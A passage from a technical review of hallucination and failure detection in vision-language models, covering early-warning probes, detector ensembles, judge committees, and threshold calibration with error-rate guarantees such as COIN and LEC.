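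They showed this more clearly by rearranging one probe's scores. With a 1% budget, the probe had an AUROC of 0.9998 and an early-warning rate of 24%. Shuffling the token scores within each response raised the early-warning rate to 96%, but it left the highest score unchanged, so the AUROC did not change. Removing every score except the highest lowered the rate to 1%, also without changing the AUROC. Neither altered version could run as a real monitor, but AUROC does not distinguish them from one that could.

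With a 1% limit on false alarms, the frozen probes' early-warning rates fell to 43% on Apertus, 18% on Llama and 8% on Mistral. The rates were about as low (46%, 20% and 12%) on programming and medical prompts from sources the probes had not trained on, even with thresholds set for 5% false alarms. The false-alarm rate on those prompts was only 0.3%, so the thresholds were in effect much stricter there, which alone could account for the drop.

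Even a 5% false-alarm budget produces many false alarms when failures are rare. About 32 in 1,000 Apertus responses contained a loop. The frozen probe caught all of them, 21 of them before the loop began, but it also raised about 54 false alarms on the other 968. Stopping the model at every alarm would interrupt more responses without loops than with them.

### Applying the test to hallucinations

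De Negri and colleagues say that PREWARN suits any failure with a marked onset, including hallucinated names of people or places, but they leave those tests to future work. Their distinction between three tasks applies directly to VLMs. The perplexity of a finished answer can only be used to classify that answer, and the same is true of the layer-20 probe of Ashok and colleagues if it uses the final output token. If a model answers "1970" when the right answer is "1882", the mistake starts with the first token or soon after, so a warning has to come from the image and question, as it does in HALP. Only longer outputs, such as image descriptions, leave room for a monitor to warn partway through.

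Such a test would need labels for individual words. *HalluWord* (2026) has them for hallucinations in VLMs' own responses, with 1,500 responses per model. Probes trained separately for each model had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.93, but these scores measure detection of wrong words rather than early warning. Wang and colleagues also measured word-level detection. In image descriptions, token probability was almost useless for identifying objects that weren't in the photograph, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.58, while a linear probe on hidden states scored 0.88 to 0.97.

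The comparison with random alarms would be just as important for descriptions. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that words later in a description are more often hallucinated, so a monitor could appear to predict mistakes by tracking position alone. The loop study has the same weakness, since loops on Apertus and Llama usually start after a normal response would have ended, and De Negri and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly measure length.

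These numbers don't apply to hallucinations. A loop lasts until the model hits the length limit, and the text before it may already be repetitive, but a hallucination can be a single wrong word in an otherwise accurate description, with no build-up for a probe to detect 100 tokens ahead. The poor result for log-probability doesn't apply either, because that baseline flagged the unusually high confidence typical of loops, while a perplexity monitor for hallucinations flags low confidence.

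The false-alarm budget would also need a new definition. Between 3% and 9% of the responses in the main test set contained loops, which left plenty of normal responses for measuring false alarms. If most long descriptions contain at least one mistake, few fully correct ones will be left for setting a threshold, and an evaluator might instead have to limit the share of correct sentences that the monitor interrupts. A description can also contain several mistakes, and an alarm between the first and second is late for the first but early for the second.

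Researchers also disagree about how to score an alarm that comes before the mistake. According to De Negri and colleagues, Itkin's 2026 study of hallucination onset measures how quickly a detector reacts once the hallucination has started, and counts any earlier alarm as a miss. An alarm 20 tokens before a false claim would count as a success under PREWARN but a miss in Itkin's evaluation.

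## Ensembles of many detectors

HALP's probes worked best at different layers in different VLMs, so a developer who wants to use a single probe has to search for the right layer in each model. EnsemHalDet, a detector ensemble Miyazato and colleagues released in April 2026, does not rely on any one layer. Other groups have combined token probabilities with a model's own assessment of its answer, or combined the outputs of several judge models.

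### From 1,320 detectors to ten

Llama-3.2-11B-Vision has 40 layers with 32 attention heads each, which makes 1,280 possible attention detectors and 40 hidden-state detectors. EnsemHalDet narrows them down in six steps:

1. The VLM answers a question, and the system averages each head's output and each layer's hidden state over all the tokens of the answer.
2. Principal component analysis (PCA) shortens each averaged hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 128, the length of a head's output. It keeps the directions along which the hidden states vary most.
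3. For every head and every layer, a separate logistic regression learns to predict whether the answer is wrong.
4. Half of the validation questions serve to rank the detectors by AUROC. The best 30 attention detectors and the best 10 hidden-state detectors stay in.
5. On the other half, greedy selection starts from nothing and keeps adding the detector that most improves the combination. It stops at ten detectors, or earlier if no addition helps.
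6. A final logistic regression learns how much weight to give each chosen detector. This is known as stacking.

Greedy selection favours a detector that corrects the others' mistakes over one that is accurate but redundant. Suppose three detectors each judge 80% of answers correctly. A majority vote is right about 90% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 80% if they all fail on the same answers.

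The same holds for averaged scores. Each score contains some noise, meaning variation unrelated to whether the answer is right. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every detector and correlation $\rho$ between any two, the average of $n$ scores has a noise variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Averaging ten detectors that each have an AUROC of 0.80 and normally distributed noise gives an AUROC of 0.94 if the correlation between their noise is 0.2, but only 0.82 if it is 0.8. With a correlation of 0.8, averaging even an unlimited number of such detectors would give only 0.83.

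### Results against three earlier detectors

The three rival methods come from work on text-only models, and each of them trains a single classifier:

- SAPLMA applies a small neural network to one layer's hidden state at the last token. Azaria and Mitchell introduced it in 2023, and *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how they tested it on topics left out of its training.
- MIND uses the last layer, and joins the hidden state at the last token to the average over all tokens. *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States* (2024) designed it to train without human labels.
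- MHAD, from *Detecting Hallucination in Large Language Models Through Deep Internal Representation Analysis* (2025), picks informative neurons from many layers and joins them into one long vector. Miyazato and colleagues had to rebuild it from its description, and they tried it on attention outputs, hidden states and feed-forward outputs.

The questions came from CRAG-MM (3,874 questions) and MMMU-Pro (1,730). The VLMs answered MMMU-Pro's multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones. A tenth of each set was used for testing, about 390 questions from CRAG-MM and 170 from MMMU-Pro. The table gives AUROC, plus the standard deviation over five runs for the best versions of MHAD and EnsemHalDet.

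| Dataset and VLM | SAPLMA | MIND | Best MHAD | Best EnsemHalDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG-MM, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.817 | 0.822 | 0.850 ± 0.019 | 0.860 ± 0.013 |
| CRAG-MM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.797 | 0.830 | 0.867 ± 0.012 | 0.874 ± 0.019 |
| CRAG-MM, Pixtral-12B | 0.730 | 0.750 | 0.784 ± 0.012 | 0.818 ± 0.021 |
| MMMU-Pro, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.850 | 0.866 | 0.889 ± 0.023 | 0.860 ± 0.036 |
| MMMU-Pro, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.615 | 0.686 | 0.751 ± 0.055 | 0.762 ± 0.021 |
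| MMMU-Pro, Pixtral-12B | 0.791 | 0.801 | 0.822 ± 0.034 | 0.826 ± 0.027 |

According to the abstract, EnsemHalDet consistently outperforms earlier methods, but it scored lower than MHAD, and even MIND, with Llama on MMMU-Pro. Only its lead with Pixtral on CRAG-MM is larger than both standard deviations. The other four leads are between 0.004 and 0.011.

The test sets are too small to confirm leads of that size. The VLMs got about 80% of the CRAG-MM questions wrong, which leaves only 60 to 80 right answers to rank against the wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.86 on such a set has a standard error of about 0.02.

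Each method's best version in the table was also chosen by its test results. The hidden-state version of EnsemHalDet beats the attention version of MHAD in four of the six comparisons, and its average lead over all six is less than 0.01.

### What the combination adds

Miyazato and colleagues also tested the top-ranked single detector of each type, which shows how much of the result comes from combining detectors. The combined columns use stacking.

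| Dataset and VLM | Best head | Heads combined | Best layer | Layers combined | Heads and layers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG-MM, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.787 | 0.843 | 0.857 | 0.860 | 0.849 |
| CRAG-MM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.842 | 0.871 | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.874 |
| CRAG-MM, Pixtral-12B | 0.744 | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.818 |
| MMMU-Pro, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.812 | 0.857 | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.854 |
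| MMMU-Pro, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.749 | 0.740 | 0.737 | 0.762 | 0.748 |
| MMMU-Pro, Pixtral-12B | 0.737 | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.826 | 0.802 |

Most of EnsemHalDet's lead on CRAG-MM comes from shortening the vectors with PCA, not from using many detectors. Combining layers raised AUROC by at most 0.003 over the best single layer. Removing PCA lowered the best layer's AUROC by 0.09 to 0.10 for all three VLMs, probably because a regression with thousands of weights overfits on about 3,100 training answers. With PCA, a single layer beat every version of MHAD for Llama and Pixtral and came within 0.004 of the best version for Qwen.

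Combining layers helped more on MMMU-Pro, by 0.015 to 0.025. Combining heads helped most, by 0.03 to 0.065 in five of the six comparisons. Each head carries only a small part of what the model computes, so different heads can miss different errors. Hidden states overlap much more, because each layer adds to the previous layer's state. This difference may explain why combining heads helped more, but Miyazato and colleagues did not measure how strongly the detectors' errors correlate, and they say they cannot explain why ensembles work better.

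Combining several heads may help partly because the ranking of individual heads depends on luck. Half of the CRAG-MM validation set is about 190 questions, with roughly 40 right answers, so each detector's AUROC is uncertain by about 0.03. The top-ranked of 1,280 heads therefore likely happened to suit those questions, and keeping several heads protects against a bad pick.

Noisy selection also hurts the mixed version, which can choose from the same layers as the hidden-state version, plus the heads. With perfect selection it would never do worse than that version, but it did worse in four of the six comparisons.

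The rule for combining the chosen detectors hardly mattered. A plain average of their outputs came within 0.005 of stacking in every case.

### Running time and coverage

Generating an answer took 2.5 seconds without any detector. Extracting the internal vectors raised this to 3.1 seconds for the attention version of EnsemHalDet, 4.6 for the hidden-state version and 5.2 for the mixed one. MHAD took 3.0 to 3.2 seconds. Once the vectors are ready, the classifiers take under two thousandths of a second, so the 20- to 80-fold speed advantage the paper reports for EnsemHalDet's classifiers over MHAD's makes no practical difference. The extraction times probably depend heavily on the code, since SAPLMA uses only one vector from one layer and still took 3.8 seconds.

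The paper doesn't report coverage or risk. If a model is wrong 80% of the time and the scores of its right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.86 would let the system answer about 7% of the questions at 20% risk and under 3% at 10% risk. Even a perfect ranking would let it answer only 25% at 20% risk. Under the same assumptions, raising the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.86, as EnsemHalDet did for Llama, adds about one percentage point of coverage at 20% risk, or four questions in the test set.

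Miyazato and colleagues did not include perplexity or any other output-based score, so their results don't show how much any of these detectors improves on the baseline that needs the least compute.

### Token probabilities and a model's own verdict

Azachi, Eliyahu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs*, started from token probabilities instead. They had LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 describe 350 images and kept only descriptions with at least one hallucination. Seven students derived four statements, such as "There is a handbag", from each description and labelled them true or false. Of the 1,400 statements, 42.9% were false.

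For each statement, the method takes the token probabilities from the matching part of the description. Because these passages vary in length and a simple classifier needs a fixed number of inputs, the method summarises the probabilities as statistics. These include the mean, the standard deviation and the mean logarithm, which is equivalent to perplexity. Other statistics describe how the probabilities rise and fall along the passage.

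A second set of probabilities comes from running the finished description through the model again without the image. If "handbag" has a probability of 0.6 with the image, a probability of 0.55 without it means the image had little effect on the prediction, while 0.05 means it had a large effect. The two sets were closely related, with an average correlation of 0.74.

The third input comes from asking a VLM whether the statement matches the image. It is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Azachi and colleagues asked the LLaVA model that had written the description and PaliGemma, a separate model with 3 billion parameters. They averaged the results over 100 random splits, each with 1,000 statements for training and 200 for testing. For table entries that combine inputs or use probabilities, the classifier is a logistic regression.

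| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.606 |
| Token probabilities with and without the image | 0.615 |
| LLaVA's verdict | 0.632 |
| LLaVA's verdict and token probabilities | 0.651 |
| PaliGemma's verdict | 0.757 |
| PaliGemma's verdict and token probabilities | 0.761 |
| Both verdicts | 0.772 |
| Both verdicts and token probabilities | 0.771 |

Token probabilities detected hallucinations almost as well as LLaVA's verdict on its own output and took much less compute, since a verdict requires another run of the VLM for every statement. But neither was much better than guessing. Combining them raised AUROC by 0.015 to 0.028 over the verdict alone, depending on the classifier.

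Asking a different model helped far more. PaliGemma's verdict was 0.125 better than LLaVA's, perhaps because a model that hallucinated a handbag when describing the picture tends to do so again when asked about it. Token probabilities did not improve the logistic regression when it already included both verdicts.

### Probes against a committee of judges

The SHROOM-Visions competition compared detectors on the finer task of marking which characters of a response are hallucinated. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports entries from 27 teams on responses in English, French, Italian and Chinese. One score is the correlation between a detector's probability for each character and the share of human annotators who marked it. Another is overlap, the number of characters that both the detector and the annotators marked divided by the number that either marked.

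Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, built a committee of five judges and a set of probes. The judges came from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. Four were fine-tuned, each on a different sample of the data so that their errors would differ, and the fifth was prompted with six examples. The probes were small transformers that used hidden states from all layers of Qwen3-VL as it read a response, usually one written by another model. They could compare each word with the image. The table gives averages over the four languages, calculated from the team's results on held-out training data.

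| Detector | Correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe, on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.446 | 0.416 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-VL judge | 0.460 | 0.408 |
| Best single judge, fine-tuned Gemma 4 | 0.474 | 0.426 |
| Committee, at least one vote | 0.468 | 0.411 |
| Committee, at least two votes | 0.505 | 0.449 |
| Committee, at least three votes | 0.487 | 0.428 |

The committee did better than the probes on both measures in all four languages, but it needs five runs of large models, whereas a probe needs one run and a small extra network. The best probe was about as good as a judge from the same model family. The committee's results also depend on its voting rule. When one vote was enough to mark a character, the committee did worse than its best member, because every judge's false alarms counted.

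Adding the probes to the committee did not improve results overall. Ehsan and colleagues attribute this to the probes making many of the same errors as the judges. Another team, Risotto_AI_Funghi, did combine judges with probes and finished behind the Vroom-Vroom committee in all four languages.

In the official test, the committee ranked first by correlation in French, Italian and Chinese and second in English. These rankings are uncertain. In Chinese, for example, the committee's correlation was 0.608 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.71) and the runner-up's was 0.581 (0.48 to 0.68), so the intervals largely overlap.

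The competition doesn't measure coverage or risk either. Vázquez and colleagues note that annotators found no hallucination in 15.5% to 25.5% of the test responses, depending on the language, while the systems left 30.7% to 46.0% unmarked. A product that showed only unmarked responses would therefore show some with hallucinations, but the scores don't measure how many.

### When one detector is enough

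Work on text-only models suggests why combining layers often adds little. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, gave three models prepared responses, some factual and some hallucinated, and found that the average hidden states of the two groups differ along one direction. Removing that direction lowered a linear probe's AUROC from 0.928 to 0.499, no better than guessing. The signal appears in a run of neighbouring layers, so detectors on those layers probably use much of the same information.

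With stronger regularisation, which keeps the weights small, a probe on the best layer had an average AUROC of 0.952. Averaging probes from the five best layers gave 0.954, and averaging probes from all layers gave 0.944. Combining five layers was more useful when the best layer was unknown than as an improvement on it, since a probe fixed at the middle layer scored 0.941. These figures would probably be lower for answers the models wrote themselves.

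Finding one good detector still takes labelled data of the right kind. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detection methods on 17 text-only datasets and found that no type of method was best in every case. In question answering, SAPLMA and MIND each beat the other on two of the four main models, and both beat perplexity on all four. But on a multilingual reading test with Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity did best of the three, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.75 for MIND and 0.68 for SAPLMA.

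A developer with a few thousand labelled answers and access to hidden states can therefore start with one well-regularised probe on the best layer. Adding other layers should raise AUROC by between 0 and 0.025. A larger ensemble is worth trying when the individual detectors are weak, as single attention heads are, or when there is too little data to identify the best one. If the developer has enough compute for extra runs, adding a different model is more promising.

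## Confident errors and promised error rates

A threshold that keeps the error rate below 10% on the calibration questions may not keep it there on later questions. Phillips and colleagues measured the difference between the two error rates in text-only models, and other groups have tried to guarantee a limit on the error rate for VLMs.

### Measuring how well a system meets its target

The study tests four small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-4B and Ministral-8B) on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (multiple-choice medical questions rewritten as open ones). A language model judged whether each answer was right.

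Phillips and colleagues compared four warning scores:

- Sequence log-likelihood ranks answers exactly as perplexity does.
- Semantic entropy uses ten sampled answers per question.
- A semantic entropy probe predicts from a hidden state whether the semantic entropy would be above the median, which saves the sampling.
- A correctness probe predicts from a hidden state whether the answer is right.

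Both probes are logistic regressions on the hidden state just before the answer begins. Each combined score comes from another logistic regression, whose inputs are the correctness probe's output and one of the other three scores.

For each model and dataset, 700 questions served for training, 150 for choosing thresholds and 150 for testing. Given a target risk $\alpha$, the system used the most permissive threshold with an error rate of at most $\alpha$ on the 150 calibration questions. Target calibration error (TCE) is the average gap between the target and the risk on the test questions, for targets from 5% to 30%:

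$$\text{TCE} = \operatorname{mean}_{\alpha}\,\left|R_{\text{test}}(\alpha) - \alpha\right|$$

If targets of 10%, 20% and 30% lead to risks of 16%, 22% and 29%, the gaps are 6, 2 and 1 percentage points and the TCE is 0.03.

TCE penalises a risk below the target as much as one above it, although a user who asked for at most 10% would probably accept 4%. It can also penalise refusals, because the study substitutes the model's overall error rate for the missing risk when a system answers nothing. On MedicalQA, where Gemma got 83% of the questions wrong, six of the seven scores have a TCE of 0.657, which is about what refusing every question at every target would produce. If those systems did refuse every question, they received the worst TCE in the study without giving any wrong answers.

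### The better signal changes with the model

The table gives results on TriviaQA for semantic entropy, the correctness probe and the combination of the two.

| Model | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, probe | AUROC, both | TCE, entropy | TCE, probe | TCE, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.041 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.045 | 0.063 | 0.077 |
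| Gemma-3-4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.215 | 0.074 | 0.057 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.029 |

Semantic entropy was the better detector for Llama and Ministral, and the probe was better for Qwen. With only 150 test questions, each AUROC has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.05, so Qwen's gap of 0.044 could be due to chance. The rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.34 and 0.54, so each may catch errors that the other misses.

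A better ranking did not always bring the risk closer to its target. For Qwen, the combination had the highest AUROC of the three scores but also the highest TCE. Small differences in TCE mean little, however, because if a system answers 60 test questions with a true risk of 10%, chance alone shifts the measured risk by about three percentage points on average.

### Wrong answers with zero entropy

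Many of Qwen's TriviaQA answers had a semantic entropy of zero, and some of these were wrong. No threshold can separate tied answers, so the risk cannot fall below the error rate of the zero-entropy answers unless the system refuses every question. Phillips and colleagues call this limit a risk floor.

The correctness probe can lower the floor because it gives different scores to answers tied at zero. In Qwen's tied group, it often gave wrong answers higher warning scores than right ones. Suppose 80 answers are tied and eight of them are wrong, so the floor is 10%. If the 40 answers the probe rates safest include only one of the eight mistakes, the system can return just those 40 at a risk of 2.5%.

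For Ministral on BioASQ, none of the three entropy-based scores, which in this study include log-likelihood, reached a risk below 15% at a useful coverage. When the developer set a strict target error rate, the actual rate stayed well above it. Adding the probe lowered TCE from 0.187 to 0.070 for log-likelihood, but only from 0.071 to 0.061 for semantic entropy.

Adding the probe to semantic entropy also lowered AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791, but it improved excess AURC (the AURC minus that of a perfect ranking) from 0.132 to 0.114. The combination was apparently better at ranking the most trusted answers, which count most in AURC, and worse at ranking the rest. Both changes are small for a test of 150 questions.

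### Where combining does not help

For Llama on TriviaQA, semantic entropy alone had a higher AUROC, a lower excess AURC and a lower TCE than semantic entropy combined with the probe. In the detailed results, adding the probe raised AUROC in only five of the twelve pairs of model and dataset, and lowered TCE in only five. The average AUROC rose from 0.826 to 0.839 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.760 to 0.744 on BioASQ and from 0.702 to 0.691 on MedicalQA. These averages contradict the paper's statement that the combined method consistently improved AUROC over the entropy baselines on all three datasets.

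On MedicalQA the models were right only 17% to 23% of the time, and Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that combining semantic entropy with the probe did not reliably improve TCE there. In the most striking case, Ministral, semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.772, and adding the weaker probe, which had an AUROC of 0.569, lowered it to 0.628.

A logistic regression should give almost no weight to a nearly useless input. This one probably did not because it was trained on the same 700 questions as the probe. The probe is more accurate on those questions than on new ones, so the regression gives it too much weight. The paper calls this bias mild. A developer could avoid it by training the regression on questions that were not used to train the probe.

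Pairing log-likelihood with the probe comes closest to the method Ashok and colleagues tested on a VLM, which averaged perplexity and a probe. The pairing had a higher AUROC than log-likelihood alone in ten of the twelve cases. But its AUROC was always within 0.015 of the probe's alone, so log-likelihood added very little.

### How a calibration set can bound the error rate

The threshold rule in that study accepts any threshold whose observed error rate is within the target, which leaves no margin for chance variation. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that ordinary thresholds of this kind generally do not guarantee the error rate among accepted answers. Wang, Duan and colleagues offer one way to add a margin in *COIN*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. COIN limits the false discovery rate, which in this setting means risk.

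Suppose the target is 10% and 100 calibration answers pass a threshold that the developer fixed in advance. If the true error rate were exactly 10%, a batch of 100 answers would contain five or fewer mistakes 5.8% of the time, and four or fewer 2.4% of the time. A developer who sees four mistakes can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%, but five mistakes are slightly too many. The Clopper–Pearson bound generalises this reasoning. For $w$ mistakes among $m$ accepted answers, it is the highest error rate at which so few mistakes would still have a probability of at least $\delta$:

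$$R_{\text{upper}} = \max\left\{R : P\left(\text{Binomial}(m, R) \le w\right) \ge \delta\right\}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 8.9% for four mistakes in 100 and 10.2% for five.

COIN can also use Hoeffding's inequality, which is quicker to compute but looser. This adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2m}$ to the observed error rate, or 12.2 percentage points for 100 answers. *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025), a successor method, uses a simpler counting rule that requires the number of mistakes plus one not to exceed $\alpha$ times the number of accepted answers.

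| Rule | Mistakes allowed in 100 accepted answers at a 10% target | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Observed error rate | 10 | None |
| LEC | 9 | Risk of at most 10% on average over calibration sets |
| Clopper–Pearson | 4 | Risk of at most 10%, with 95% confidence |
| Hoeffding | None: even zero mistakes is not enough | Risk of at most 10%, with 95% confidence |

Strict targets need many labelled answers. Even with no mistakes, the Clopper–Pearson bound requires 29 accepted answers for a 10% target, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%.

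All these guarantees assume that the new questions come from the same population as the calibration questions, and the calculation cannot test that assumption. If users start sending blurrier photographs or harder questions, the error rate may exceed the bound.

### Trying many thresholds

In practice, a developer tries many thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes, which may have passed by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds, the number of mistakes allowed in 100 answers falls from four to two.

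COIN omits the correction and instead requires every stricter threshold to pass as well. Taken literally, this condition cannot be met when no two answers have the same score. A threshold that accepts only one answer has an upper bound of 95% on its error rate even if that answer is right, so the procedure fails at the first step. Elsewhere the paper describes choosing the largest threshold that passes, on the grounds that risk tends to rise as the threshold loosens. If the experiments used that version, the 95% confidence is not strictly guaranteed.

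In *IntroConformal*, Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) split a VLM's response into separate claims and withhold the doubtful ones. One of their scores compares hidden states from middle and late layers, and the other is the probability of "Yes" when the same model checks the claim against the image. They calibrate on 400 responses with a nominal target error rate of 10%, but after correcting for up to 20,000 possible thresholds, they can guarantee only an error rate no higher than 17%.

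Even the 17% doesn't limit the error rate among the claims users see. The method averages the share of wrong claims in each response over all responses, counting a response as zero if it withholds every claim. A system that withheld half of its responses entirely and got 34% of the claims wrong in the others would still average 17%.

### Error rates with COIN and LEC

In text experiments, COIN's error rate usually stayed comfortably below the target. Wang and colleagues used half of each dataset for calibration and averaged the results over 100 random splits. With Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA and a target of 15%, the average error rate was 12.6%. It fell to 10.2% when they used only a tenth of the questions for calibration, because a smaller calibration set requires a wider margin. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, COIN kept 85% of the same model's correct answers at a 15% target, 36 percentage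 points more than an earlier method called conformal alignment.

The appendix of the preprint *COIN* (2025) reports multimodal results for five VLMs with 2 to 13 billion parameters on the 218 questions of MM-Vet, with semantic entropy as the warning score. The average error rate stayed below the target for every model, but error rates varied much more between splits than in the text experiments, and some splits exceeded the target. This is unsurprising because each half had only about 109 questions. The preprint gives no figures for how many right answers the VLMs kept on MM-Vet, so a low error rate could have come with very low coverage.

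At a target error rate of 5% on TriviaQA, LEC kept 72% of Qwen2.5-14B's right answers, compared with 62% for the Clopper–Pearson bound, while Hoeffding's inequality gave no usable threshold. LEC can keep more answers because it controls only the average error rate over calibration sets. With Qwen2.5-3B and a target of 10%, the average error rate over 500 splits was 9.87%, so a large share of the individual splits must have been over 10%, and a developer who calibrates only once could exceed the target. Wang and colleagues also tested LEC on ScienceQA and MM-Vet v2 with four VLMs and report that the observed error rates stayed below the target.

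### The cost of a guarantee on images

*Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both coverage and how often the error rate exceeded its target. It used LLaVA-1.5-7B to score 3,000 claims, each stating that an object was present in a different photograph. The score is the claim's average log-probability with the photograph minus its average log-probability with a black image, so a claim scores low if the photograph makes no difference.

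The paper's own method, BCEA, rescores borderline claims by running the model on five enlarged crops of the photograph and keeping the highest score. The table compares ways of setting the threshold over 300 random splits, with $\delta = 0.1$. Each cell gives coverage, then the share of splits in which the test risk exceeded the target.

| Threshold rule | 5% target | 10% target | 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|
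| No crops, corrected bound | 14%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 28%, 0% |
| Crops for borderline claims, corrected bound | 6%, 0% | 32%, 0% | 42%, 0% |
| Crops, bound without correction for many thresholds | 32%, 21% | 43%, 11% | 52%, 16% |
| Crops, observed error rate only | 37%, 55% | 45%, 47% | 55%, 48% |
| Crops, threshold set on the scores without crops | 47%, 100% | 60%, 100% | 80%, 100% |

Choosing the threshold by the observed error rate led to errors above the target in about half of the splits. An uncorrected bound exceeded the target much less often, but still in more than the intended 10% of splits. The corrected bound never exceeded it, but at a 5% target the system withheld 86% of claims when it didn't use crops and 94% when it did. It withheld more with crops because BCEA also searches over seven definitions of "borderline", which makes the correction larger.

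In the last row, a developer improves the score by taking the highest of several scores but keeps the old threshold. Taking the highest can only raise a claim's score, so more false claims pass. Recalibrating the threshold on the new scores fixes this. Similarly, in the LEC experiments, sending a question to a second model when the first model's uncertainty was high broke the guarantee if the two models' thresholds were calibrated separately.

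Some of the lost coverage is unavoidable. According to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), a method that guarantees a target error rate $\alpha$ must abstain on at least $(\mu - \alpha)/(1 - \alpha)$ of the inputs when the model's error rate $\mu$ is above the target. If half of the claims are false and the target is 5%, the method must abstain on at least 47%. The rest of the 86% comes from imperfect ranking and the safety margin in the bound.

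Xu and colleagues also tested claims that LLaVA made itself, taking one mentioned object from each of 1,563 image descriptions. About 21% of these claims were false. At a 10% target error rate, the corrected bound allowed 24% of the claims without crops and 34% with them, but at a 5% target it allowed none.

### The same threshold with fewer video frames

In text-only experiments, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* found that thresholds applied to a different dataset missed their target in 14 of 16 cases. Results can be better when the questions stay the same and only the evidence gets worse, as in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (January 2026).

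In that study, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer to 300 multiple-choice questions from the NExT-QA dataset. The 9.4% risk and 63.7% coverage reported earlier for a threshold of 0.71 came from the usual 15 to 18 frames per video. When the model received only six frames per video for the same questions, the risk without a threshold rose from 23.6% to 27.4%. With the threshold still at 0.71, the risk was 9.3% and coverage fell to 53.7%.

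The threshold therefore kept the error rate where it had been, but coverage fell by ten points. The paper still calls the model overconfident, because its median confidence was 0.9 even with two-thirds of the frames removed. That standard seems too strict. Accuracy fell by only about four points, so most questions were still answerable from six frames, and average confidence fell by about three points. The paper acknowledges that removing frames does not necessarily remove relevant information.

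Token probabilities are better evidence that the model is overconfident. In a separate run, the model answered with a single letter, and the average probability of its chosen letter was the measure of confidence. When it saw frames only from the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

The stable overall risk also hides differences between types of question. The table uses the 0.71 threshold, with 100 questions of each type.

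| Question type | Coverage, all frames | Coverage, six frames | Risk, all frames | Risk, six frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (why or how) | 57% | 40% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Temporal (order of events) | 53% | 40% | 17.0% | 7.5% |
| Descriptive (who, what or where) | 81% | 81% | 7.4% | 13.6% |

On descriptive questions, the system answered as often as before, but its mistakes rose from 6 to 11. On the other two types, it answered less often and made fewer mistakes. These counts are small, but even with all the frames, 17% of the answers to temporal questions were wrong, while the overall risk was 9.4%. The formal guarantees allow this gap because they limit the error rate only over the whole mix of questions. A developer who needs at most 10% errors on temporal questions has to calibrate on temporal questions alone, and the Clopper–Pearson bound would require at least 29 accepted answers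 of that type, even if all of them were right.

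## What detectors may be reading instead of the image

A detector can predict mistakes without checking anything against the picture. Some questions are harder than others, and the end of a long description is usually less reliable than its beginning. A score that tracked only these differences would have an AUROC above 0.5, but it could fail when the questions or the prompt changed. Four papers from 2026 measure how far detectors rely on such shortcuts, or how well they work on new data and new models.

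### Seven detectors against a word's position

Researchers at Princeton University ran the most direct test, in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (October 2026). Six open VLMs described 5,000 photographs from MSCOCO, a dataset whose annotators marked the objects in each picture. An object counted as a hallucination if a caption mentioned it but the annotators had not marked it. Between 15% and 26% of the objects mentioned were hallucinations, depending on the VLM. The labels come from string matching, which could not distinguish the colour orange from the fruit, so the researchers excluded the word "orange".

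None of the seven detectors compared is a trained probe. Each calculates a warning score for a word with a fixed formula, although four have settings, such as the choice of layer, that need tuning on labelled captions. Two detectors use output probabilities, and the other five use hidden states or attention.

| Detector | What counts as a warning sign |
|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood (NLL) | The word had a low probability |
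| Entropy | The probability was spread over many possible words |
| Internal Confidence (IC) | No hidden state at an image position points strongly to the word |
| Contextual Lens (CL) | The word's hidden state resembles none of those at the image positions |
| GLSim | The word's hidden state differs from those of the most relevant image patches and the end of the prompt |
| SVAR | Little of the word's attention goes to the image |
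| PAS | Much of the word's attention goes to earlier words in the caption |

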